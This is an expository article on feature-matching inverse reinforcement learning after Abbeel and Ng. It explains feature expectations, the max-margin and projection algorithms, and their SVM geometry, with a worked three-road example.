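# Feature-matching inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward from expert feature expectations

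## What does inverse reinforcement learning start from, and what does it look for?

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what an agent does and looks for what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent is usually a skilled person, such as a driver. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, higher for the situations the agent prefers. Stuart Russell introduced the name in 1998, though control theorists had studied much the same question since the 1960s as "inverse optimal control". Engineers mostly want the reward function so that a machine can do the task.

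*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced feature-matching inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known measurements, called features, and looks for a way of acting whose average feature totals equal the expert's.

### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes sequential choice. For a car on a motorway, a state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as steering towards the left lane. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action, which allows for other drivers behaving unpredictably. "Markov" means that these chances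 depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. A start distribution gives the chance that a drive begins in each state. The model also has a reward R(s) for each state and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It amounts to a complete driving style, with an answer ready for every situation. Driving by a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the value of the policy is the discounted total of the rewards along the way, averaged over everything that is random:

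V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting keeps the total finite on a drive with no end and determines how far ahead an action's consequences matter. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that a state with a low immediate reward may still have a high value if high rewards usually follow it. For example, braking behind a lorry reduces speed now but avoids a collision a few seconds later.

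Reinforcement learning methods look for a policy with the highest possible value. Some calculate this policy from the transition probabilities, while others start without those probabilities and learn by trial and error, in the world or in a simulator. All of them need someone to supply the reward.

Specifying a reward function by hand is difficult. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a motorway driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and from pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function has to put an exact weight on each. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They add that the goal may be easy to state in English, perhaps as maximising the driver's personal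 happiness, but an algorithm needs a number for every state. Engineers they had talked to in industry adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour came out right, and Abbeel and Ng had the same experience with their own robots.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an MDP whose reward is missing, along with recorded trajectories of an expert demonstrating the task. The expert may be a person or an existing program. People teach each other to drive in roughly this way, by demonstrating rather than by giving the learner a table of weights.

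### Why not simply copy the actions?

A more direct way to use demonstrations is to skip the reward and copy what the expert did. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward, and behavioural cloning, which copies the expert directly. Behavioural cloning treats each recorded moment as a labelled example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. It can work very well. Osa and colleagues cite ALVINN, a 1980s driving project at Carnegie Mellon University, whose neural network steered a vehicle across North America with a single hidden layer of five units.

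A driver's actions determine which situations the driver meets next. Supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a cloned policy breaks that assumption as soon as it makes a mistake. If the car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it enters a position that a careful expert never occupied. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from there, so the next error is more likely and probably larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

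*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do. If the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. In some problems the excess does grow at that rate. If errors did not compound, one would expect about Tε wrong actions. For a policy that errs 1% of the time on a 100-step task, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, which is also the largest total loss possible on that task, so the bound guarantees nothing.

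Current driving models show something similar. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on simple turns at junctions. Four of them were scored on plans that started from positions a human driver had reached, and those plans succeeded in 86–95% of turns. When all six drove by themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they completed 36% of turns on average, and none completed more than 68% in any simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient. In one model, the researchers could observe the drift directly. Inside junctions, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself. Compounding errors are probably not the whole explanation, because small errors also build up on straight roads, where most of the models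 steer back.

How bad the problem gets depends on the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that with discrete actions the damage grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, and that a suitable training loss can sometimes remove it. They prove that with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, there are systems where a smooth, deterministic imitator ends up with an error exponentially larger than its error on the expert's own states, even though every disturbance dies away by itself. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this result, and so can a learner whose demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

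Their proof covers any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, and they explicitly include inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, but being able to try out a policy and see where it leads does help. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learner's policy, gets the right action from the expert for each state the learner reached, adds these answers to the training set and fits the policy again. The expert must therefore remain available during training. Feature-matching inverse reinforcement learning needs nothing more from the expert after the demonstrations, but it does need a model or simulator of the world.

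The other argument for learning the reward is that it can apply to situations the expert never faced. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after an expert has shown it some routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which is useless at a junction the expert never reached. If the robot has learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a sensible route through streets that appear in no demonstration. A reward can also suit a machine whose body differs from the expert's, for which the same actions might be impossible or a bad idea. Abbeel and Ng trace this idea to reinforcement learning's presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The city example relies on the robot having learned the right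 preferences, though an expert who chose those roads for the scenery would have left much the same record.

### Features and the linear reward

A completely free reward function has one unknown number for every state, and a few minutes of driving visit very few of the states there are. Abbeel and Ng therefore restrict its form. The designer chooses k features, each of them a measurement between 0 and 1 that can be read off any state, and collects them in a list φ(s). One feature might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise, another might be 1 when it has just hit something. The reward is then assumed to be

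R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

where w is a list of k weights, one per feature. Suppose there are only the two features just mentioned, with weights of 0.2 for the middle lane and −0.8 for a collision. Driving in the middle lane earns 0.2 per step, and a collision there earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Abbeel and Ng also require that the sizes of the true weights, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

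The assumption that the reward is linear in the features is less restrictive than it sounds, because a feature can be any function of the state, including a highly nonlinear one. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every combination of state and action, the linear form can represent any reward. But a demonstration in one state would then carry no information about other states. The method therefore depends on someone choosing a short list of features that contains what the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng left automatic feature selection as an open problem.

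The learner is given the states, actions, start distribution, discount factor and features. It also has the transition probabilities, or a simulator in their place, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a good policy for any given reward. The expert provides a set of trajectories, which need only record the sequence of states, whereas behavioural cloning also needs the expert's actions. The learner does not have the weights w, and its only information about the expert's policy comes from the recorded trajectories.

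### From the true reward to the expert's performance

In the first full treatment of the problem, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had the more ambitious goal of describing every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, and then picking one.

In the simplest case the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the MDP has finitely many states. Write the unknown rewards as a list R, and relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is a₁. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a. The expert's values V, one per state, satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, because the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more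 valuable states, that is, when P_{a₁}V is at least P_aV in every state. (The reward of the present state drops out of the comparison, since the driver collects it whatever the action.) Putting the two together yields the condition in the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives it:

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Everything here is known except R, and R enters linearly, so a standard linear program can search for solutions quickly.

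Far too many rewards satisfy this condition. The plainest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good and so fits the reckless driver as well as the careful one. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences to their program. They favoured rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards, and rewards that are zero in most states. These are reasonable tie-breakers, but nothing in the demonstrations supports them, and Ng and Russell acknowledged that others might work as well.

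They also considered the more realistic case in which the learner has only sampled trajectories. Here they already used a reward that is linear in features. Their algorithm alternates between choosing weights that distinguish the expert from a collection of other policies and adding the best policy for those weights to the collection.

Abbeel and Ng kept that alternation in 2004 but changed the goal. They still assume that some true reward R* = w*·φ exists and that the expert is trying to maximise it, though not necessarily succeeding. They promise a policy whose value under R* is at most ε below the expert's, where ε is a small amount the user chooses, but they no longer promise to find w*. Degeneracy does much less harm to this goal, because the learner can be wrong about the weights and still drive as well as the expert. The drawback is that the argument for rewards as the transferable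 part of a task depends on having the right reward, and a policy that matches the expert on one set of roads is not guaranteed to do so on another.

The linear form of the reward makes it possible to guarantee a score under a reward that nobody has seen. Whatever the weights are, a policy's value depends on its behaviour only through the expected discounted total of each feature, and the learner can estimate the expert's totals from the demonstrations.

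## Why is it enough to match the expert's feature expectations?

The weights in a linear reward are the same at every step of every drive, so they can come outside the averaging that defines a policy's value. With Σ standing for the sum over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, Abbeel and Ng rewrite the value like this:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

V(π) = w·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

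V(π) = w·μ(π)

The first line is the definition of value, and the second puts w·φ(s) in place of the reward. The third line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. What remains inside the brackets is a list of k numbers, one per feature, which depends on the policy but not on the weights:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

These numbers are the policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name a "somewhat misleading" abbreviation, since each number is an expected discounted total. For a car that never leaves the middle lane, the middle-lane feature averages 1 per step, but with γ = 0.9 its feature expectation is 10. Suppose a policy's feature expectations are 8 for the middle lane and 0.5 for collisions. With the earlier weights of 0.2 and −0.8, its value is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2.

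Two drivers with the same totals earn the same under every linear reward, however differently they handle a particular junction.

### A world with three roads

A small MDP makes the geometry easier to see. Each state has two features, speed and scenery. A driver begins in a start state with features (0, 0), chooses one of three roads, and stays on it forever. Road A is a motorway with features (1, 0) at every step, road B is a slow coast road with features (0, 1), and road C has a fair amount of both, with features (0.6, 0.6). The discount factor is 0.5.

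The start state contributes nothing. From then on, a driver on road A collects (1, 0) at every step, discounted by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on:

μ(A) = (0, 0) + (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) × (1, 0) = (1, 0)

The discounts add up to 1, so each road's feature expectations equal its features: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. A driver with weights (0.5, 0.5) gets a value of 0.5 from A, 0.5 from B and 0.6 from C.

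### How much does a near miss cost?

If the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's exactly, the two values are equal too, whatever w is. An exact match is too much to ask for in practice. Suppose instead that μ(π) is within a distance ε of μ_E, where distance has its ordinary geometric meaning: the length ‖x‖ of a list x is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

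The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It holds because w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine is never more than 1. The last step requires w to have length at most 1. This follows from Abbeel and Ng's condition that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, because the square of that sum equals the squared length of w plus terms that cannot be negative.

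The bound holds for every w of length at most 1, including the true weights w*, so the learner doesn't need to identify w*.

If the expert takes road C and the learner takes road A, their feature expectations differ by (0.4, −0.6), a distance of about 0.72. Under weights of (0.5, 0.5) the learner does worse than the expert by 0.1, and under (1, 0) it does better by 0.4. But under weights of about (−0.55, 0.83), which point from the learner's feature expectations toward the expert's, it does worse by the full 0.72. Weights like these exist for any gap, which is why *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes matching as both necessary and sufficient for equal performance. A learner could ignore the scenery total if it knew the expert cared only about speed, but without that knowledge it has to match both totals.

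How small ε should be depends on the discount factor. With features between 0 and 1, each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so an ε of 1 is a rough match when γ = 0.5 and a close one when γ = 0.99, where totals can reach 100. Abbeel and Ng average over the start distribution, so a matching policy may do better than the expert from some starting states and worse from others. Gammelli and colleagues ask for a match from every starting state, a stronger condition that gives a stronger guarantee.

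The bound also limits how much better than the expert the learner can do. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". For example, if the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the expert takes road A, a learner that matches the expert gets 0.5, even though road C would give 0.6.

### Estimating the expert's totals from demonstrations

The learner estimates μ_E from m recorded trajectories. For each one, it multiplies the features at step t by γᵗ and adds up the results, and then it averages the m totals:

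μ̂_E = (1/m) × (total of drive 1 + total of drive 2 + … + total of drive m)

The hat marks an estimate. If features depend on actions as well as states, the calculation is the same but the recordings must include the actions.

An estimate of the expert's feature expectations from a limited number of recorded drives can be off by chance. An expert who chooses between A and B with equal probability has feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5), but may well take A six times in ten drives, which gives an estimate of (0.6, 0.4). Recording more drives makes a large error of this kind less likely. The policy may also match the estimate only approximately. The total error is at most the sum of the two, so if the estimate is within ε/2 of the expert's true feature expectations and the policy's are within ε/2 of the estimate, the policy's are within ε of the true ones.

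The other error comes from cutting the recordings short. The sum runs for ever and a demonstration does not. If the recording keeps the first H states, the missing part of each total is at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to ε and solving for H gives the length in Abbeel and Ng's paper:

H = log_γ( ε(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.1, 44 steps are enough at γ = 0.9, and 688 are enough at γ = 0.99. Syed and Schapire use a simpler formula, (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))), which gives slightly longer lengths of 47 and 691 steps. With either formula, making ε ten times smaller at γ = 0.9 adds only about 22 steps.

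In the three-road world with ε = 0.1, the formula gives a recording length of five states, the start and four on the road. A recording of road A then gives (0.9375, 0) instead of (1, 0). The shortfall of 0.0625 is within the allowance, but more recordings of the same length would not reduce it, because they all stop at the same point.

### Mixed policies

An expert who takes A on half of its trips and B on the other half has feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5), and none of the three roads has those totals. The learner can match them by tossing a coin before it sets off. A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start, with fixed chances, and follows it throughout. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are

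μ = λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂)

The feature expectations are an average because a fraction λ of the drives follow π₁ from beginning to end and the rest follow π₂. For A and B with λ = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

It matters that the toss happens only once. In a hypothetical town, two right turns in a row lead to a garage and two left turns in a row lead to a petrol station. A driver who tosses a coin once per trip to choose between "always right" and "always left" reaches each place on half of the trips. If the driver instead tosses a coin at each turn, they reach each place on only a quarter of the trips and end up somewhere else on the remaining half.

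Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that remembering the toss is unnecessary. They use a policy's occupancy measure, x(s, a), which is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The learner averages the occupancy measures of the policies in the mix, weighting each by its chance of being picked. In each state, the new policy then chooses actions in proportion to their averaged visits. In the town, the new policy turns right half the time at the first junction. At the junction beyond a right turn, it always turns right, because only the "always right" driver gets there.

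The construction works because the discounted visits to a state obey a linear rule. They equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. If two occupancy measures satisfy this rule, so does their average, and any non-negative numbers that satisfy it are the occupancy measure of some ordinary policy. Feature expectations are sums of features weighted by visits, so *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the policy with the averaged occupancy measure also has the averaged feature expectations.

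A mixed policy never has a higher value than the best policy in the mix, because its value is an average of the values of those policies. But the learner does not know which policy is best. A is best under weights of (1, 0), and B is best under (0, 1). The coin toss has a value of 0.5 in both cases, the same as the expert.

### The feature-expectation polytope

The feature expectations of each deterministic policy, which takes a single fixed action in each state, form a point in k-dimensional space. Mixing these policies can produce any weighted average of their points. Together, these averages make up the feature-expectation polytope, a solid with flat sides and a finite number of corners. It contains the feature expectations of every policy, including those that choose actions at random.

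For the three roads, the polytope is a triangle. With speed on the horizontal axis and scenery on the vertical axis, A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1), and the coin toss is at the midpoint of the edge between them, (0.5, 0.5). C is at (0.6, 0.6), only about 0.14 beyond that midpoint on the side away from the origin, so the triangle is long and shallow. The origin lies outside the triangle because the driver has to take some road. The shortened recording of road A, at (0.9375, 0), also lies outside, just short of the edge between A and B. An estimate of the expert's totals may therefore be a point that no policy can reach, and then the learner can only get as close as possible.

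Larger problems have far too many deterministic policies to list. With |A| actions and |S| states there are up to |A| to the power |S|. Five actions in 100 states already give about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Most of these policies need not be corners. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an extreme example with a single feature and two steps. The first step leads at random to one of m states, and in each state the agent chooses whether to collect a 1 or a 0. Each state is twice as likely as the one before, so each of the 2ᵐ possible sets of choices has a different expected total. Ten states give 1,024 different totals, all on the line from 0 to 1. The line's only two corners come from always collecting 0 and always collecting 1.

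Finding one corner is much easier than listing them all. For any weights w, some corner maximizes w·μ, and a policy with those feature expectations is optimal for the reward w·φ. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds such a policy, so the learner can explore the polytope by choosing weights and solving the resulting problem.

### Same totals, different driving

With only three roads, matching the expert's totals determines how often the learner takes each road, because every point of the triangle corresponds to exactly one mix of A, B and C. This is true only because there are so few roads. Suppose there were also a road D with features (0.5, 0.5), and the expert always took it. A learner that tosses a coin between A and B would match the expert's totals exactly without ever driving on D. A learner that takes D on any fraction of its trips and tosses the coin on the rest would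 match them too.

Ziebart and colleagues call feature matching ambiguous for this reason. To choose among the matches, they pick the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, so that it favours no path more than the totals require. In the four-road world, A, B and D each get a third of the trips. C gets none, because any trip on it would push the sum of the two totals above 1. This rule gives a unique answer, but the answer still differs from what the expert does.

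This difference hardly matters for the original goal, since the learner only had to earn as much as the expert on average, and it does. But it matters to someone who cares about individual trips. Under weights of (1, 0), road D yields 0.5 every time, while the coin toss yields 1 on half of the trips and 0 on the rest. For such cases, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets a stricter target, requiring the whole distribution of the learner's returns (the discounted totals of individual trips) to be close to the expert's. It extends the guarantee to unknown weights on known features, though the set of policies to search may become too large when the features are arbitrary.

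The totals also don't include anything the designer left out of the feature list. If road A runs past a school and no feature represents this, the coin toss still counts as a perfect match for an expert who always takes D.

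## How does the max-margin loop find reward weights and a policy?

Once a learner has estimated the expert's feature expectations, it still has to find a policy, or a mixture of policies, that produces them. There are too many policies to check them all, so the max-margin loop of Abbeel and Ng builds up a short list. In each round, the loop searches for a reward under which the expert does clearly better than every policy on the list. It then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy for that reward and adds that policy to the list. Once no such reward exists, some mixture of the listed policies comes close to the expert's feature expectations.

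### The six steps

Write π(j) for policy number j on the list and μ(j) for its feature expectations. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy π(0), for example at random, and calculate μ(0). Set the round number i to 1.
2. Find the weights w(i) under which the expert beats all the earlier policies by the largest possible margin, t(i).
3. If t(i) ≤ ε, stop.
4. Use a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy π(i) for the reward w(i)·φ(s).
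5. Calculate μ(i), or estimate it by running π(i) in a simulator many times and averaging the totals.
6. Add 1 to i and go back to step 2.

The loop uses the demonstrations only in step 2, through μ_E. Step 4, the inner step, takes most of the computing time. Abbeel and Ng assume for simplicity that this step finds an exactly optimal policy, but say that an approximate algorithm causes no special difficulty.

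The loop makes progress because the expert's driving policy is one of those the learner can choose in step 4. The best policy for w(i) must therefore score at least as well under w(i) as the expert does. Once this policy is on the list, the expert no longer beats the whole list under w(i), so step 2 must return different weights. The margin can't grow from one round to the next, since each new policy only adds a constraint on the weights.

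### Choosing the weights

For any given weights w, the expert's lead over policy j is w·μ_E − w·μ(j). The margin is the smallest of these leads, and step 2 looks for the weights that make it as large as possible:

maximise t

subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(j) + t for every earlier policy j = 0, 1, …, i − 1

and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The unknowns are t and the k weights, however many states there are.

Without the limit on the length of w, t would have no maximum whenever the expert is ahead, since doubling the weights doubles every lead. Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the absolute values of the true weights, but in step 2 they limit the length of w, which still allows the true weights. This makes t a Euclidean distance. If they limited the sum in step 2 as well, the step would be a linear program, and t would measure the largest gap in any single feature.

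It also makes the calculation a quadratic program, because the length of w involves the squares of the weights. The usual form of a quadratic program has a quadratic quantity to minimise and only linear conditions. To get there, divide the weights by the margin and call the result v, so that v = w/t. Each condition then requires the expert to lead by at least 1 under v. A larger margin corresponds to a shorter v, which gives

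minimise ‖v‖²

subject to v·(μ_E − μ(j)) ≥ 1 for every earlier policy j

Standard software solves such problems quickly. The original weights are v divided by its length, and the margin is 1/‖v‖. This form works only if some weights give the expert a strictly higher value than every policy on the list.

An implementation can add further conditions, which may change what the loop can learn. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), includes working code for the loop that requires every weight to be zero or more. This may be reasonable for a feature such as scenery, but it prevents the loop from finding a reward that penalises collisions. A designer using this code would have to redefine the collision feature to be 1 when the car has not hit anything.

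### A hyperplane between the expert and the list

A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard method for separating two groups of points. It finds the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with the widest possible empty strip around it. Abbeel and Ng point out that step 2 is the same problem. The expert's feature expectations are the only point in one group, labeled +1, and the earlier policies' feature expectations form the other group, labeled −1.

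The usual SVM conditions are v·μ_E + b ≥ 1 for the expert and v·μ(j) + b ≤ −1 for each policy, where the number b shifts the hyperplane without turning it. The SVM solver finds the shortest v that meets these conditions. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives v·(μ_E − μ(j)) ≥ 2, which is the condition from the quadratic program with a 2 in place of the 1. This doubles v but doesn't change its direction, so an ordinary SVM solver can carry out step 2. However, most SVM software allows some points on the wrong side with a penalty, which must be set high enough to prevent this.

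In the picture, the expert's point lies on one edge of the strip and the nearest policies lie on the other. The hyperplane runs down the middle, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the expert. The margin t is the full width of the strip. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, instead draw the hyperplane through the expert's point, as far as possible from the earlier policies, and get the same weights. They also note that the expert beats every mixture of the earlier policies as well as each policy alone, because a mixture's value is an average of its policies' values.

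The strip's width, the margin t, is also the distance from the expert's feature expectations μ_E to those of the nearest mixture of earlier policies, which explains why the loop ends up matching the expert. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) describes finding the widest strip as equivalent to finding the two closest points of the groups' convex hulls. A group's convex hull contains every weighted average of its points. Here, the expert's hull is the single point μ_E, and the other hull contains the feature expectations of every mixture of the earlier policies. The vector w points from the nearest mixture to the expert.

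The largest margin t equals the distance between the expert and the nearest mixture of policies on the list. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expert's lead over that mixture can't exceed this distance under weights of length at most 1, and its smallest lead over a single policy can't exceed its lead over the mixture. Weights of length 1 pointing from the nearest mixture to the expert achieve this limit. If some policy on the list were less than t behind the expert under those weights, adding a little of it to the mixture would bring the mixture closer to the expert, so the mixture would not have been the nearest.

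### The loop on three roads

Suppose the expert always takes road C, so μ_E is (0.6, 0.6), and the learner starts with road A, at (1, 0). The whole run looks like this, with values rounded to two decimals:

| Round | Policies on the list | Weights (speed, scenery) | Margin t | Values of A, B and C | Inner step picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.55, 0.83) | 0.721 | −0.55, 0.83, 0.17 | B |
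| 2 | A, B | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.141 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.85 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | not unique | 0 | – | nothing: the loop stops |

In round 1, the best weight vector points from A's feature expectations to the expert's. The difference is (−0.4, 0.6), and dividing it by its length of 0.721 gives (−0.55, 0.83). The speed weight is negative because the learner has compared the expert only with a driver on A, and the expert collects less speed and more scenery. Under this reward, the slow coast road, B, scores far higher than the expert's own choice.

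In round 2, the expert has to beat both A and B. Its lead is −0.4w₁ + 0.6w₂ over A and 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ over B. The smaller lead is largest when both weights are 0.71, which makes both leads 0.141. In the rescaled form, v is (5, 5). The empty strip now lies between C and the line through A and B. Speed and scenery add up to 1 at A and B and to 1.2 at C, so the hyperplane is the line where they add up to 1.1. Road C has the highest value under these weights, so the inner step picks it.

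Once C is on the list, the expert's lead over it is zero under any weights, so t can't be more than 0 and the loop stops. The weights (0.71, 0.71) still achieve this margin, as do (0, 0) and any other positive weights where neither is more than 1.5 times the other. The choice among them depends on the solver. The rescaled quadratic program has no solution in this round because no v can put the expert ahead of its own road by 1, so code that uses this form has to check for this case separately.

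### Finishing with a person or a mixture

The loop returns the whole list of policies. When it stops with t ≤ ε, there are no weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by more than ε. This also holds for the true weights w*, so at least one policy on the list is at most ε worse than the expert under the true reward, although the loop does not identify which one.

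With ε = 0.15, for example, the run above would stop in round 2 with only A and B on the list. A is right for an expert who cares only about speed, and B for one who cares only about scenery. The wrong choice gives a value of 0, compared with the expert's 0.6. Stanford's course notes on the method, *Imitation Learning*, conclude that when t is small, one of the candidate policies must do nearly as well as the expert under all possible weights, and their version of the loop returns the single policy that matches best. Here, neither A nor B does nearly as well as the expert under all weights, since each is 0.721 away from the expert. A mixture that chooses between them by a fair coin toss does, because its feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5), only 0.141 away.

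Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to turn the list of policies into something the learner can use. In the first, the designer tests the policies and picks one that performs acceptably. The designer may find a policy that suits the task better than the expert's. But testing takes time and requires someone who can recognise good driving.

The other way needs no human judgement. It uses a further quadratic program to find the mixture closest to the expert:

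minimise ‖μ_E − μ‖²

subject to μ = λ₀μ(0) + λ₁μ(1) + … + λₙμ(n)

with every λⱼ ≥ 0 and λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

Each λⱼ is the probability that the learner picks policy j at the start of a drive. The smallest distance is the margin t from the last round, so the mixture's value is within ε of the expert's. After round 2 on the three roads, the program gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each. After round 3, it gives C a probability of 1 and A and B probabilities of 0. If the designer wants a single policy instead of a random choice among several, Syed and colleagues' construction turns any mixture into one.

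With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 of the policies on the list, because by Carathéodory's theorem any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. With two features, three policies are always enough, and sometimes all three are necessary. For example, an expert who takes each of the three roads on a third of trips has feature expectations of about (0.53, 0.53), inside the triangle, and only an equal mixture of A, B and C matches them exactly.

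The theorem also helps a designer who would rather pick a policy by hand. At least one policy in a mixture is as good as the mixture itself, so the designer only has to examine the policies in the reduced mixture. With 15 features, that is at most 16 policies, however many rounds the loop has run.

### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a version of the loop that needs no quadratic program. The projection method keeps track of a single mixture, with feature expectations μ̄, and improves it a little in each round. At the start, μ̄(0) is just μ(0), and the weights w(1) are μ_E − μ(0). When the inner step of round i has found a new policy, the method draws a line from the current mixture through the new policy's feature expectations and moves to the point on this line closest to the expert:

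μ̄(i) = μ̄(i−1) + α(μ(i) − μ̄(i−1))

α = (μ(i) − μ̄(i−1))·(μ_E − μ̄(i−1)) / ‖μ(i) − μ̄(i−1)‖²

The difference that remains gives the weights and the margin for the next round:

w(i+1) = μ_E − μ̄(i)

t(i+1) = ‖μ_E − μ̄(i)‖

This replaces only step 2 of the loop. The method doesn't scale the weights to length 1, but multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

Zahavy and colleagues use α to update a mixed policy as the loop runs. In each round, they multiply the probability of every earlier policy by 1 − α and give the new policy a probability of α. The mixture is therefore ready when the loop stops, whereas Abbeel and Ng construct it afterwards. Zahavy and colleagues also show that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general algorithm from 1956 for minimising a function over a convex set. They note that the projection method projects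 onto a line in each round to avoid projecting onto the whole feature-expectation polytope.

On the three roads, with the expert on C and a start on A, the calculation goes as follows:

- **Round 1.** The weights are (0.6, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.6), and t is 0.721. The inner step picks B.
- **Round 2.** The line runs from A in the direction (−1, 1), so α = (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. The new mixture is at (0.5, 0.5), a fair coin toss between A and B. The weights are (0.1, 0.1), t is 0.141, and the inner step picks C.
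- **Round 3.** The line runs from (0.5, 0.5) in the direction (0.1, 0.1), so α = 0.02/0.02 = 1. The new mixture is C alone, at (0.6, 0.6), and t is 0.

The margins and the roads are the same as before, but in round 3 the weights are μ_E − μ̄ = (0, 0). This happens at every exact match, because the method builds its weights from the remaining difference, which is then zero. All three roads are equally good under these weights, so running the inner step again could return any of them. Anyone who wants to inspect a reward has to use the weights from an earlier round, such as (0.1, 0.1) from round 2.

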